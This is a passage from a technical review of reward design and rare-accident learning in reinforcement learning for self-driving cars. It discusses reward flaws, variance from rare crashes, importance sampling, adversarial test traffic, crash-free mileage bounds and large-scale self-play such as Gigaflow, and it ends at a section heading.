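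In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of this practice in a small grid world. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. A reward function for this task has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

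They trained a simple learning algorithm with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the resulting agents actually performed. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, the agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. How well a reward function works in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in another.

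The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the task. Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score, 97% of the participants added shaping. For 53%, the final reward function failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid, where the best policy under the reward was not the best policy for the task. Of the 22 participants who could be checked for overfitting, 15 had abandoned a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly easy to fail, since someone who tries four rewards has several chances to do so.

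Most of the participants made the mistake of rewarding each situation according to how good it was, without working out what the rewards would add up to over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty because it was better than being thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Roach's reward has the same flaw. Standing still at a red light is correct, but when every step there earns reward, waiting for the next red light can earn more than driving on.

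A grid world is far simpler than a city street, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, so the percentages may not carry over to driving research. Reward tuning can still bias comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes its reward while training SAC and then uses that reward to compare SAC with PPO, the tuning itself gives SAC an advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help a particular algorithm learn.

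Language models can now tune the reward, as in *LearningFlow* (2025), where agents generate reward functions for CARLA and adjust them during training. In one published example, the generated advice is to use a large collision penalty from the first episode, whereas Knox and colleagues suggest increasing it gradually. Automation makes tuning faster, but the reward can still end up fitted to one algorithm.

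### A penalty for getting too close

Most rewards penalise a collision only once it happens. Abouelazm and colleagues added a penalty for the risk beforehand, so that the car gets feedback while it can still brake. For a car following another, they compute the gap that it would need if the leader suddenly braked as hard as possible:

$$r = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

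The formula assumes that the following car accelerates at $a$ for a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently at $b$, while the leader brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$. With their settings (0.3 seconds, 6, 4 and 8 m/s²) and both cars driving at 6 metres per second, the required gap is 7.4 metres. In one dimension, the penalty for an actual gap $x$ is

$$P = \left[\left(\frac{x}{r}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

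The penalty is 0.06 at 7.4 metres, 0.78 at half that distance and 1 at contact. For vehicles on crossing paths, it depends on the time to collision instead of the distance. A separate penalty applies to fixed clearances that do not depend on speed.

The DQN policies were trained at seven intersections without traffic lights in one CARLA town and tested at three others. They received a camera image and laser-scanner data, and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. The two baselines used the full reward with parts removed. One combined progress with traffic rules, and the other added shaping for lane position, speed and comfort. All versions had the same rewards for arriving, crashing and leaving the road.

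| | Progress and rules | With driving style and comfort | With risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, light traffic | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Collisions, medium traffic | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| Collisions, heavy traffic | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Off-road, light traffic | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Off-road, medium traffic | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Off-road, heavy traffic | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
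| Success, light traffic | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Success, heavy traffic | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that their reward lowers collision rates by 21% on average. The table shows that the drop is 21 percentage points from the stronger baseline, or about 42% in relative terms. However, the share of drives that left the road rose by almost 10 points on average, which cancels nearly half of the improvement if both kinds of failure count equally. The researchers describe the increase in drives leaving the road in heavy traffic as a necessary trade-off.

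Shaping the reward for driving style almost eliminated off-road driving but made no real difference to collisions in heavy traffic, so the benefits of shaping can be narrow. The risk penalty is also a form of shaping, because it penalises closeness rather than harm, and it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. It helped substantially, but the best-performing policy still crashed on one drive in five in light traffic and nearly two in five in heavy traffic.

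### Reward functions of 2025 and 2026

The papers in the audit are old, but more recent reward functions have many of the same features. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards both distance along the lane and speed, and penalises straying from the lane centre. A faster car covers more distance per step, so the first two terms reward much the same thing. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses more than a dozen hand-set weights, including a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling.

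*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the car's whole reward for that stretch with −5. A crash therefore never scores better than standing still in the same stretch, which avoids one fault that the audit found. But the score is −5 whether the car scrapes a bumper or hits a pedestrian at speed.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. In CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues' own reward divides 100 points over the whole route and subtracts one more point for a collision. The table applies the indifference test to these two rewards and to the one with the risk penalty. For simplicity, it leaves out rewards earned along the way, except progress in CaRL, which is nearly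 the whole reward.

| Reward function | Success | Crash | Success rate at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 29% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 38% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, crash at top speed | 50 | −50 | 50% |
| CaRL, crash halfway | 100 | 49 | None, since the crash beats parking |

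Under the pedestrian penalty, a car could hit someone on six out of ten trips and still score higher than if it had stayed parked. These few example rewards can't show how common the problem is today. The figures also cover only the reward, so a method with a separate limit on collisions could still reject such a policy.

CaRL fails the test most clearly, yet its policy drives much better than Roach. Its reward at each step is

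$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_i - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each $p_i$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, with a final penalty $T$ of 1. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that beginners would not learn to stay parked. Because there are only 100 points to collect, waiting at traffic lights earns nothing.

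On a benchmark of CARLA routes with dangerous situations, CaRL scored 0.36 for collisions with vehicles and 0.01 for collisions with pedestrians, while Roach scored 2.42 and 0.45. The reward explains only part of the difference, because CaRL also trained on 30 times as much data and had a longer viewing range. A more controlled experiment compared the two rewards using the same policy design and amount of data, varying only the batch size for each update. Its results are driving scores averaged over five training runs.

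| Reward | Batches of 256 steps | Batches of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The shaping helped with small batches, but with large ones, policies trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes while collecting the rewards for position and direction. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on the training set-up. Jaeger and colleagues add that their simple reward may be harder to learn from with methods such as SAC, which learn from one step at a time, than with PPO, but they did not test this.

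CaRL's policy can learn to avoid crashes despite the tiny crash penalty because crashing halfway through a route also forfeits the remaining 50 points of progress, although discounting weakens this deterrent. The deterrent only favors safer ways of driving over riskier ones. It can't train the car to stay parked in fog it can't handle, because driving halfway and then crashing still earns 49 points, while staying parked earns no points for progress.

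## Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

If the policy that maximizes the reward still crashes too often, a designer can raise the collision penalty. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that this doesn't work for very rare accidents, because a penalty large enough to discourage them makes the average return extremely hard to estimate, and training depends on that average.

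### From a rare accident to a huge variance

In their overtaking example, a drive without an accident receives a reward between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. A drive with an accident, which happens with probability $p$, receives a reward of $-r$.

If an accident occurs with probability $p$ and carries a penalty of $r$, accidents lower the average return by $pr$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $r$ is 100, the loss is only 0.01 points, and a reckless policy will easily make up for it by completing slightly more overtakes. To prevent this, $pr$ must be large compared with the ordinary rewards, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that $r$ must be far above $1/p$. With $r = 100{,}000$, accidents lower the average by 10 points, which is more than extra overtakes can make up.

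But the return now varies enormously between drives. Its variance is the average of $R^2$ minus the square of the average of $R$. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average of $R^2$, and the average of $R$ can't be further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - \big(pr + 1 - p\big)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2$$

In the example, $pr^2$ is 1,000,000 and the subtracted term is only about 121, so the standard deviation is about 1,000. The average over $n$ independent drives has a standard error of $1{,}000/\sqrt{n}$. Estimating the average return to within 0.1 points takes

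$$n = \left(\frac{1{,}000}{0.1}\right)^2 = 100{,}000{,}000 \text{ drives}$$

The learner also has to wait about $1/p$ drives, on average, for each accident, where $p$ is the probability of an accident on a single drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a probability of about one in a billion, which means about a billion drives per accident.

Training needs more than the average return, because it has to work out how to change the policy. The basic policy-gradient estimate from one drive is

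$$\hat\nabla = R\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The policy gradient estimate multiplies the return by a sum over all $T$ decisions, of which there are about 250 in the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use as their main example. After an accident, the update makes all 250 decisions less likely, although perhaps only the last ten contributed to it. The effect on the harmless decisions averages out only over many more accidents.

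### The shortage is of accidents

The huge penalty matters less than the lemma suggests. Accidents shift the average return by $pr$, and the standard error after $n$ drives is about $r\sqrt{p/n}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{pr}{r\sqrt{p/n}} = \sqrt{np}$$

The penalty cancels, leaving only the expected number of accidents, $np$. The 100 million drives contain about 10,000 accidents, enough to measure the accident rate to within 1%. Measuring it to within 10% requires 100 accidents, or a million drives.

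The condition on $r$ is also stricter than necessary. Reckless driving can gain at most 2 points in this example, from −1 to 1, so a penalty of $2/p$, or 20,000, is enough to make any accident-free policy better than one with an accident rate of $p$. With that penalty, estimating the return to within 0.1 still takes 4 million drives, down from 100 million.

At the start of training, the car hits something on most drives. Accidents become rare as the policy improves, and each further improvement takes more drives to detect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change has halved the accident rate from $p$ to $p/2$, and tests the old and new policies on $n$ drives each. The expected difference in accidents is $np/2$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1.5\,np}$. For the difference to be twice its standard deviation, $np$ must be 24. The researcher therefore needs 2,400 drives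 per policy if $p$ is 1 in 100, and 240,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Most of the failures described so far happened well before accidents became rare. Huang and colleagues' policies, and COX-Q when overtaking, had plenty of accidents to learn from, so rarity can't be the main reason they still crashed. But rarity may explain why a policy that crashes once in 1,000 drives doesn't improve to once in a million.

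Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally. They used proprietary software to train cars to merge from both sides of a road. They describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and give no accident counts. Their solution is to learn only the driving goals and leave safety to a planner with fixed constraints.

### A flat curve with an unknown accident rate

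Suppose a researcher tests the overtaking policy on 100 drives at every checkpoint. If the policy has an accident in 1 of every 10,000 drives, about 99% of the checkpoints will contain no accident, and the learning curve at those checkpoints will show only the ordinary rewards between −1 and 1. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, about 90% of the checkpoints will still contain none. The two learning curves will therefore look alike at most checkpoints, even though one policy has ten times the accident rate of the other.

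When an accident happens in a test, the average score for that checkpoint drops by about 1,000 points and recovers at the next one, so the drop looks like a glitch. A researcher who smooths the curve or discards outliers removes its only evidence of accidents.

Training runs are often too short to include a rare accident. In the CARLA comparison of six algorithms, each run lasted 18.5 hours, or roughly 560 drives at two minutes per drive. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per drive would occur in about 5% of such runs.

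### What baselines and near misses can do

A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the typical return, so that each update depends on whether a drive went better or worse than expected. In the example, the average return is about −10 if the ordinary rewards average zero. Subtracting it lowers the mean squared value from about 1,000,000 to 999,900, a reduction of 0.01%. The baseline hardly helps because almost all the variance comes from a few drives whose returns are far from the average.

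A critic is a better baseline because its estimate depends on the situation. If it has learned that driving close behind a braking lorry is dangerous, its estimate falls before the crash, so the crash doesn't count against the harmless decisions earlier in the drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that estimating the baseline suffers from the same variance. Their objection holds if the critic learns about danger only from accidents.

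A learner can also learn from near misses. Suppose one drive in 100 includes a near miss, and one near miss in 100 ends in an accident. Accidents then happen once in 10,000 drives, but a learner penalized for near misses gets useful feedback about once every 100 drives. Abouelazm and colleagues added a risk penalty that works this way, although collisions were already common in their tests.

The minimum of $1/p$ drives therefore applies to a learner that finds out about accidents only by having them in ordinary traffic, not to every learner. Near misses help if they resemble the accidents and occur more often. But if a child runs out from behind a parked van on one drive in 10,000, and the car passes the van at full speed without incident on the other 9,999, there are no near misses to learn from. The learner gets full reward for each of those 9,999 drives.

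### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, make a more general version of the argument. They divide the training data into a small critical share $\rho$, such as crashes and near misses, and ordinary driving, whose effect on the gradient averages out to zero. They then compare two estimates of the gradient. One uses all the data, and the other replaces the contribution of ordinary driving with zero. Both are correct on average, but

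$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{\text{all}}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{\text{critical}})$$

If one sample in a million is critical, leaving out ordinary driving reduces the variance at least a millionfold.

The theorem assumes that ordinary and critical samples have gradients of the same typical size. Liu and Feng consider this reasonable near the start of training, when the network's random initial weights dominate. The assumption does not fit the overtaking example, where a crash counts 100,000 points and an ordinary drive at most one. Nearly all the variance there comes from the crashes, so leaving out the ordinary drives would barely reduce it. Both estimates also use the same $n$ samples from ordinary traffic, so filtering removes noise without adding any accidents to the data.

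Liu and Feng warn against keeping only the crashes as training data. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car 100 times and the car avoids 95 of the collisions, training needs those 95 successes because they show which reactions work. Even a drive that ends in a crash may contain nothing useful until another road user does something dangerous. Deciding which moments are critical is therefore a hard problem, and the paper includes no experiment on it. The version published two years later, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), keeps the central claim that rare events in a complex environment are a major obstacle to safe driving with deep learning.

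### Making accidents common and correcting for it

Importance sampling addresses the shortage directly. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator, then gives each resulting accident a smaller weight. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) uses this method to estimate accident rates. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a traffic situation on real roads and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimate from $n$ drives is

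$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{accident}_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes dangerously hard on one real drive in 10,000, and the policy always hits it then. The simulator makes the car brake this hard on every second drive, so each simulated crash counts as only $(1/10{,}000)/(1/2) = 1/5{,}000$ of a crash. A run of 1,000 drives produces about 500 crashes, and weighting them this way gives the correct crash rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million drives for the same precision.

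This works so well because the tester already knew what causes the crash. If the policy also hits pedestrians but the simulator doesn't make pedestrians more frequent, the 1,000 drives will probably include no pedestrian crashes, and the estimate will be too low. An error in $P$ matters just as much. If hard braking is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true accident rate is ten times the estimate.

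Long drives cause another difficulty because the weights for successive moments multiply. If each step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and a few drives dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most tests that use importance sampling cover short scenes with few other road users.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents accelerated policy evaluation, a method that finds dangerous situations automatically in a simulator. It treats the surrounding traffic as an opponent that learns which behaviour leads to a crash, and weights each step to correct for the difference from normal traffic. The method requires the tester to know how traffic normally behaves in the simulator and to be able to change that behaviour.

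The test scene was a left turn across the path of one other vehicle. The policy was a fixed rule that followed the lane at constant speed, so the experiment shows how well the method measures crashes rather than how well a trained policy drives. In one version of the scene, the true rate was 1.70 crashes per million drives. The learned opponent raised the crash rate to 75% in the simulator, and the estimate of the true rate settled after about 1,000 drives.

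Xu and colleagues compare this with 1,762,193 drives for ordinary sampling:

$$\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - 1.70\times10^{-6})} = 1{,}762{,}193$$

That is the number of drives needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. One crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and measuring it with a standard error of 10% would take 100 crashes, or about 59 million drives. But the results of five runs show that the new method's estimates were not that precise either.

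| Method | Average estimate, crashes per million drives | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1.70 | – |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 2.78 | 2.88 |
| Their method with situations sorted into a grid | 2,449 | 149 |
| Cross-entropy method, also on a grid | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0 | 0 |

The main method's estimates vary between runs by more than the true accident rate. An estimate from a single run could be several times too high or too low, though it would probably still distinguish a rate of a few per million from one of a few per thousand.

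The zeros are more worrying, because five runs gave the same wrong answer. The cross-entropy method, which also learns to make crashes more frequent, likewise reported a crash rate of practically zero in an easier version where 6.3% of normal drives end in a crash. It did so even though it had produced more crashes than Xu and colleagues' method. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on a few kinds of failure and missed the rest. Consistent results between runs therefore don't prove that a test has found the important dangers.

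### Dense reinforcement learning on a test track

Dense reinforcement learning also trains the surrounding traffic, but leaves out the long stretches of data in which everyone behaves as expected. Researchers at the University of Michigan kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light, according to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023).

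The tests used real cars on two tracks in Michigan, one urban and one highway. The traffic around them was virtual, so a dangerous manoeuvre by another vehicle could not injure anyone. Michigan Engineering reports that the method can cut the required test distance by 99.99%, or a factor of 10,000, although its headline claims a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. It estimates that testing on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which a 99.99% reduction would cut to tens of thousands to tens of millions.

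The background vehicles learn to challenge the car, so the saving applies to testing, which does not make the driving policy safer. Feng expects the same approach to speed up training too, but the reported saving is not evidence that it will.

### Training on dangerous scenes

A designer can also train the driving policy itself on scenes more dangerous than normal traffic. Suppose the simulator makes a certain accident 1,000 times as frequent and doesn't correct for it with weights. This has the same effect on average return as multiplying the penalty by 1,000, but the learner gets 1,000 times as many examples of the accident, and the variance is about a thousandth of what it would be with the larger penalty.

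However, the policy then learns to drive in a world where these dangers are common, so it may brake for every parked van. Importance weights would correct this, but they would bring back the problem of highly variable weights.

In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) choose dangerous scenes according to what is difficult for the current policy, because a sudden cut-in may be hard early in training but trivial later. Of their system's two networks, one is the driving policy, trained with PPO, and the other changes recorded scenes by adjusting the car's starting state and the speeds and appearance times of up to eight road users.

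The second network learns from a comparison of how the policy drives the original scene and the altered one. A formula scores the threat in each drive from the time to collision, the distance to other road users and the road edge, and any collision or departure from the road, with emphasis on the worst moments. The network is rewarded for alterations that raise this score, so it gets feedback from near misses as well as crashes. The most threatening scenes are saved for later training, and their share of the training data grows over time.

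After 2 million miles, the policy reached a collision reward that ordinary PPO took 4 million miles to reach. Hu and colleagues report a score of 96.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on the harder half of a NAVSIM test, which uses artificially altered scenes. The best earlier system scored 94.5.

They also report that the targeted changes work much better than random ones, which would be the most useful finding for a designer. But all 18 of the paper's figures for ordinary PPO, random changes and a simplified version of the method are identical to the leaderboard results it lists for three unrelated systems. This looks like a copying error, and without the correct figures the comparison isn't evidence that targeting works better. The halved training distance comes from separate learning curves, so it may well be right.

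More threatening scenes are not always more useful. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes the robotics concept of an inevitable collision state, in which every path leads to a collision. A policy can't learn how to react in such a state, although it may learn to avoid entering one. Artificial scenes may also contain the wrong kind of danger. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that real drivers usually see the risk and make an emergency response before a crash, whereas simulated drivers often don't respond and collide too aggressively. A policy trained against them gets little practice with a driver who brakes late or swerves towards it.

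### How many clean kilometres are enough

Even a policy that never learned from rare accidents might be safe, and a tester can try to establish this by driving it. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

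After 1,000 kilometres without an accident, a car's accident rate could still be as high as one in 333 kilometres. To show that the rate is at most one in 800,000 kilometres, the car has to drive 2.4 million kilometres without an accident, which would take about nine years of non-stop driving at an average of 30 km/h. A single accident along the way raises the required distance to about 3.8 million kilometres.

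Many good cars would fail this test. A car with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2.4 million kilometres without an accident, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. An accident in the test is therefore weak evidence that the car is unsafe.

A higher confidence level requires more crash-free miles. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* requires 725,000 crash-free miles to show an improvement on a human record of one crash per 160,000 miles. That factor of about 4.5 roughly matches 99% confidence, at which $n$ crash-free miles put an upper bound of $4.6/n$ on the crash rate per mile. For crashes that happen once in 65 million miles, the requirement is 300 million miles. Distances like these led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to call for a model-based approach to safety instead of validation by mileage in *On a Formal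 Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

The bound applies only to the policy that drove the kilometres. If engineers retrain it halfway through, the earlier distance no longer counts unless they can show that the update didn't make the car more dangerous. The kilometres must also come from representative traffic, because two million kilometres on empty motorways provide almost no evidence about safety at city junctions.

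A simulator can supply 2.4 million kilometres quickly, but its traffic may be safer than real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) gives the example of a roundabout where one vehicle is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulator spaces vehicles differently from real drivers, it can produce too few collisions when the entering driver fails to give way. The tester would then calculate an upper bound on the accident rate that is correct for the simulated roundabout but could be too low for the real one.

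## Whether far more simulated driving removes the problem

The policies in most of the CARLA experiments trained on very little driving. In the comparison of six algorithms, each policy trained on 18.5 hours. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train one policy on 9,500 years of simulated driving, about 4.5 million times as much, without any recordings of human drivers. In a simulated test, the finished policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. If cars did as well on real streets, too little training would seem to be the main cause of unsafe convergence.

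### Skills that appear late in training

The best evidence for this view is that some skills appear late in training. In one test, an obstruction blocks all but one lane of a road, and cars all running the same policy have to merge.

| Training steps | What the cars do |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Avoid collisions, but only those on the right get past |
| 5 billion | Begin to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
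| 10 billion | Sometimes merge from the left lane |
| 100 billion | All get past without an incident |

In a harder test, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, and the cars managed this reliably only after a trillion training steps. Each algorithm in the CARLA comparison trained for a million steps. A step covers 0.3 seconds of one car's driving in the merging test and a fifteenth of a second in the CARLA comparison, but that difference is small next to the millionfold gap in step counts. A learning curve that is flat at a million steps cannot show what the same method would learn with more training.

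Scale also helps with rare accidents. A danger that arises once per million kilometres occurs about 1,600 times in the full training run of 1.6 billion kilometres, if the simulator can produce it.

Even a lenient reward did not prevent the policy from becoming very safe in that test. Each trip has one to four goals worth 1 point each. At the strictest setting, a collision at 10 metres per second costs 4 points. If $p$ is the share of successful trips with one goal, driving earns as much as parking when

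$$p \times 1 - (1-p)\times 4 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.8$$

If we ignore the smaller reward terms for lane position and speed, a car that crashed on almost one trip in five would still score higher than a parked one. The trained policy crashed far less often, presumably because it had learned ways to avoid collisions with almost no loss of progress.

### One network, many kinds of driver

The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. It simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving per hour, for under $5 per million kilometres. It is this fast partly because it doesn't render images. It represents road users as rectangles on a map and gives the policy their positions, sizes and speeds as numbers. The roads come from eight CARLA maps, which the researchers stretched, sheared and flipped to make 128 variants.

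A single network drives every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. If they all behaved alike, the policy would learn to handle only one kind of driver, so each road user draws its own reward weights at the start of an episode. The fixed part of the collision penalty ranges from 0 to 3 points and the red-light penalty from 0 to 1. The network receives that road user's reward weights as an input and learns a different driving style for each combination. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Because no driver can observe another's weights, all of them must learn to cope with reckless ones.

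The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally unable to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds during training so that the policy wouldn't learn to run them. When rewards are discounted, a long wait reduces the value of every later goal, which can make running the light the more rewarding choice. The team reports that the policy still waited at the longer red lights in some benchmarks.

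They also discarded about 80% of the training data. For each step, the program estimates the advantage $\hat A_t$, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic expected. It drops the step if

$$|\hat A_t| < 0.01\,\bar A_{\max}$$

where $\bar A_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantage in each batch. Driving straight on an empty road rarely surprises the critic, so most of that data disappears. Training ran 2.3 times faster as a result. Without the filter, the policy also levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark. Liu and Feng had argued for leaving out ordinary driving but ran no experiment, and this result supports them, although the filter selects surprising steps, which need not be dangerous ones.

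### What the 3 million kilometres measure

In the self-play test, 50 copies of the policy shared a map, all with the collision penalty at its maximum. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, restored CARLA's standard traffic lights and let the policy decide 15 times per second instead of about three. They also added a safety margin by making each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on every side. Every vehicle was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians.

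A policy can predict other cars more easily when they are driven by copies of itself. When two cars approach a narrow gap, each needs to predict whether the other will yield, and both follow the same policy. There were also no drunk, distracted or hurried drivers among the 50.

For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres across the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Dense city traffic probably explains part of the 33-fold difference, and the two studies may also define crashes differently. The self-play policy drove about 3.6 times as far between crashes as the national figure. The simulator counts any contact, while many light bumps between human drivers never reach the police, which makes the policy look worse by comparison. But the human drivers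 had to deal with ordinary traffic, including pedestrians.

The same policy also drove among road users that were not copies of it, in tests on CARLA, Waymax and nuPlan (a benchmark based on recordings from four cities). It scored higher than the best earlier systems on all three without training on their recordings, although the CARLA maps were related to those it had trained on. It had far more collisions per kilometre in these tests than in self-play.

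| Driver and setting | Distance per event |
|---|---|
| Gigaflow policy among copies of itself, any incident | Over 3,000,000 km |
| Gigaflow policy in CARLA traffic, collisions with vehicles | About 12 to 38 km |
| Gigaflow policy in Waymax, all collisions | At most 24 km |
| Gigaflow policy in Waymax, avoidable collisions that the researchers blamed on it | At most 880 km |
| Human drivers, United States, police-reported crashes | 829,000 km |
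| Human drivers, San Francisco | 24,800 km |

On Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, the paper reports 0.08 collisions with vehicles but does not state whether this is per kilometre or per route, so the CARLA distance is given as a range. If the rate is per kilometre, the policy hit a vehicle every 12.5 kilometres on average. If it is per route, the distance is 12.5 to 37.5 kilometres, because CARLA routes are 1 to 3 kilometres long. Either way, the distance is around 100,000 times shorter than in self-play. The policy had no collisions on LAV, another CARLA benchmark.

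In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, each shorter than 100 metres, so it drove at most about 4,400 kilometres. The raw count greatly overstates how often the policy was at fault. In 41.7% of the collisions, the vehicles or pedestrians already overlapped when the scene began. In another 55.6%, the simulator's rule-based drivers caused a collision that the researchers considered unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car. Even the recorded human drivers register collisions in 0.61% of the scenes, compared with 0.43% for the policy.

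That leaves five collisions that the researchers considered avoidable and the policy's fault. With so few, the true distance per collision could be from about 380 to 2,700 kilometres, still far below the self-play figure. The researchers also judged fault in their own policy's crashes, and in nuPlan they excused all 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Under the benchmark's automatic rule, the policy scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which means that about as many collisions counted as its fault as the researchers had excused.

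None of these tests required the policy to find road users in camera images. In CARLA, it received their exact positions. The Waymax and nuPlan scenes came from real sensor data, so some objects were hidden or appeared only at the last moment, and the policy still scored well. Gigaflow does not model objects hiding one another, so in training, a child behind a parked van would be as visible to the policy as anyone else nearby. *SHRED* (2026), which trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with separate rules of movement, points out that all road users in Gigaflow share the same vehicle dynamics. A pedestrian there therefore moves like a very short car and cannot step sideways. Rowe and colleagues have since extended self-play to camera images.

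### Self-play on recorded scenes

Recordings are a less expensive source of realistic roads. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, took nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings and kept the map and each road user's start and end points. Copies of one policy then had to drive every car to its endpoint. The reward was 1 point for arriving and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. The network had only about 50,000 parameters and trained for a day on one graphics processor.

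| | Training scenes | 10,000 new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |

The small difference between the columns is good evidence that a policy can handle new streets if it trains on thousands of varied ones. Huang and colleagues' policies, which trained in a single town, mostly failed in new towns.

A collision rate of 0.44% is worse than it sounds, because each scene lasts only nine seconds. At that rate, a car collides about once every 34 minutes, or once every 17 kilometres at 30 km/h. The true interval is shorter, since cars disappear from the scene once they reach their goals. Cornelisse and colleagues quote almost the same human crash rates as the Gigaflow paper, 800,000 and 24,800 kilometres per crash, and acknowledge that driving policies trained by reinforcement learning are still far from matching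 them. They also tested their policy among copies of itself.

### An attempt to repeat Gigaflow in Tartu

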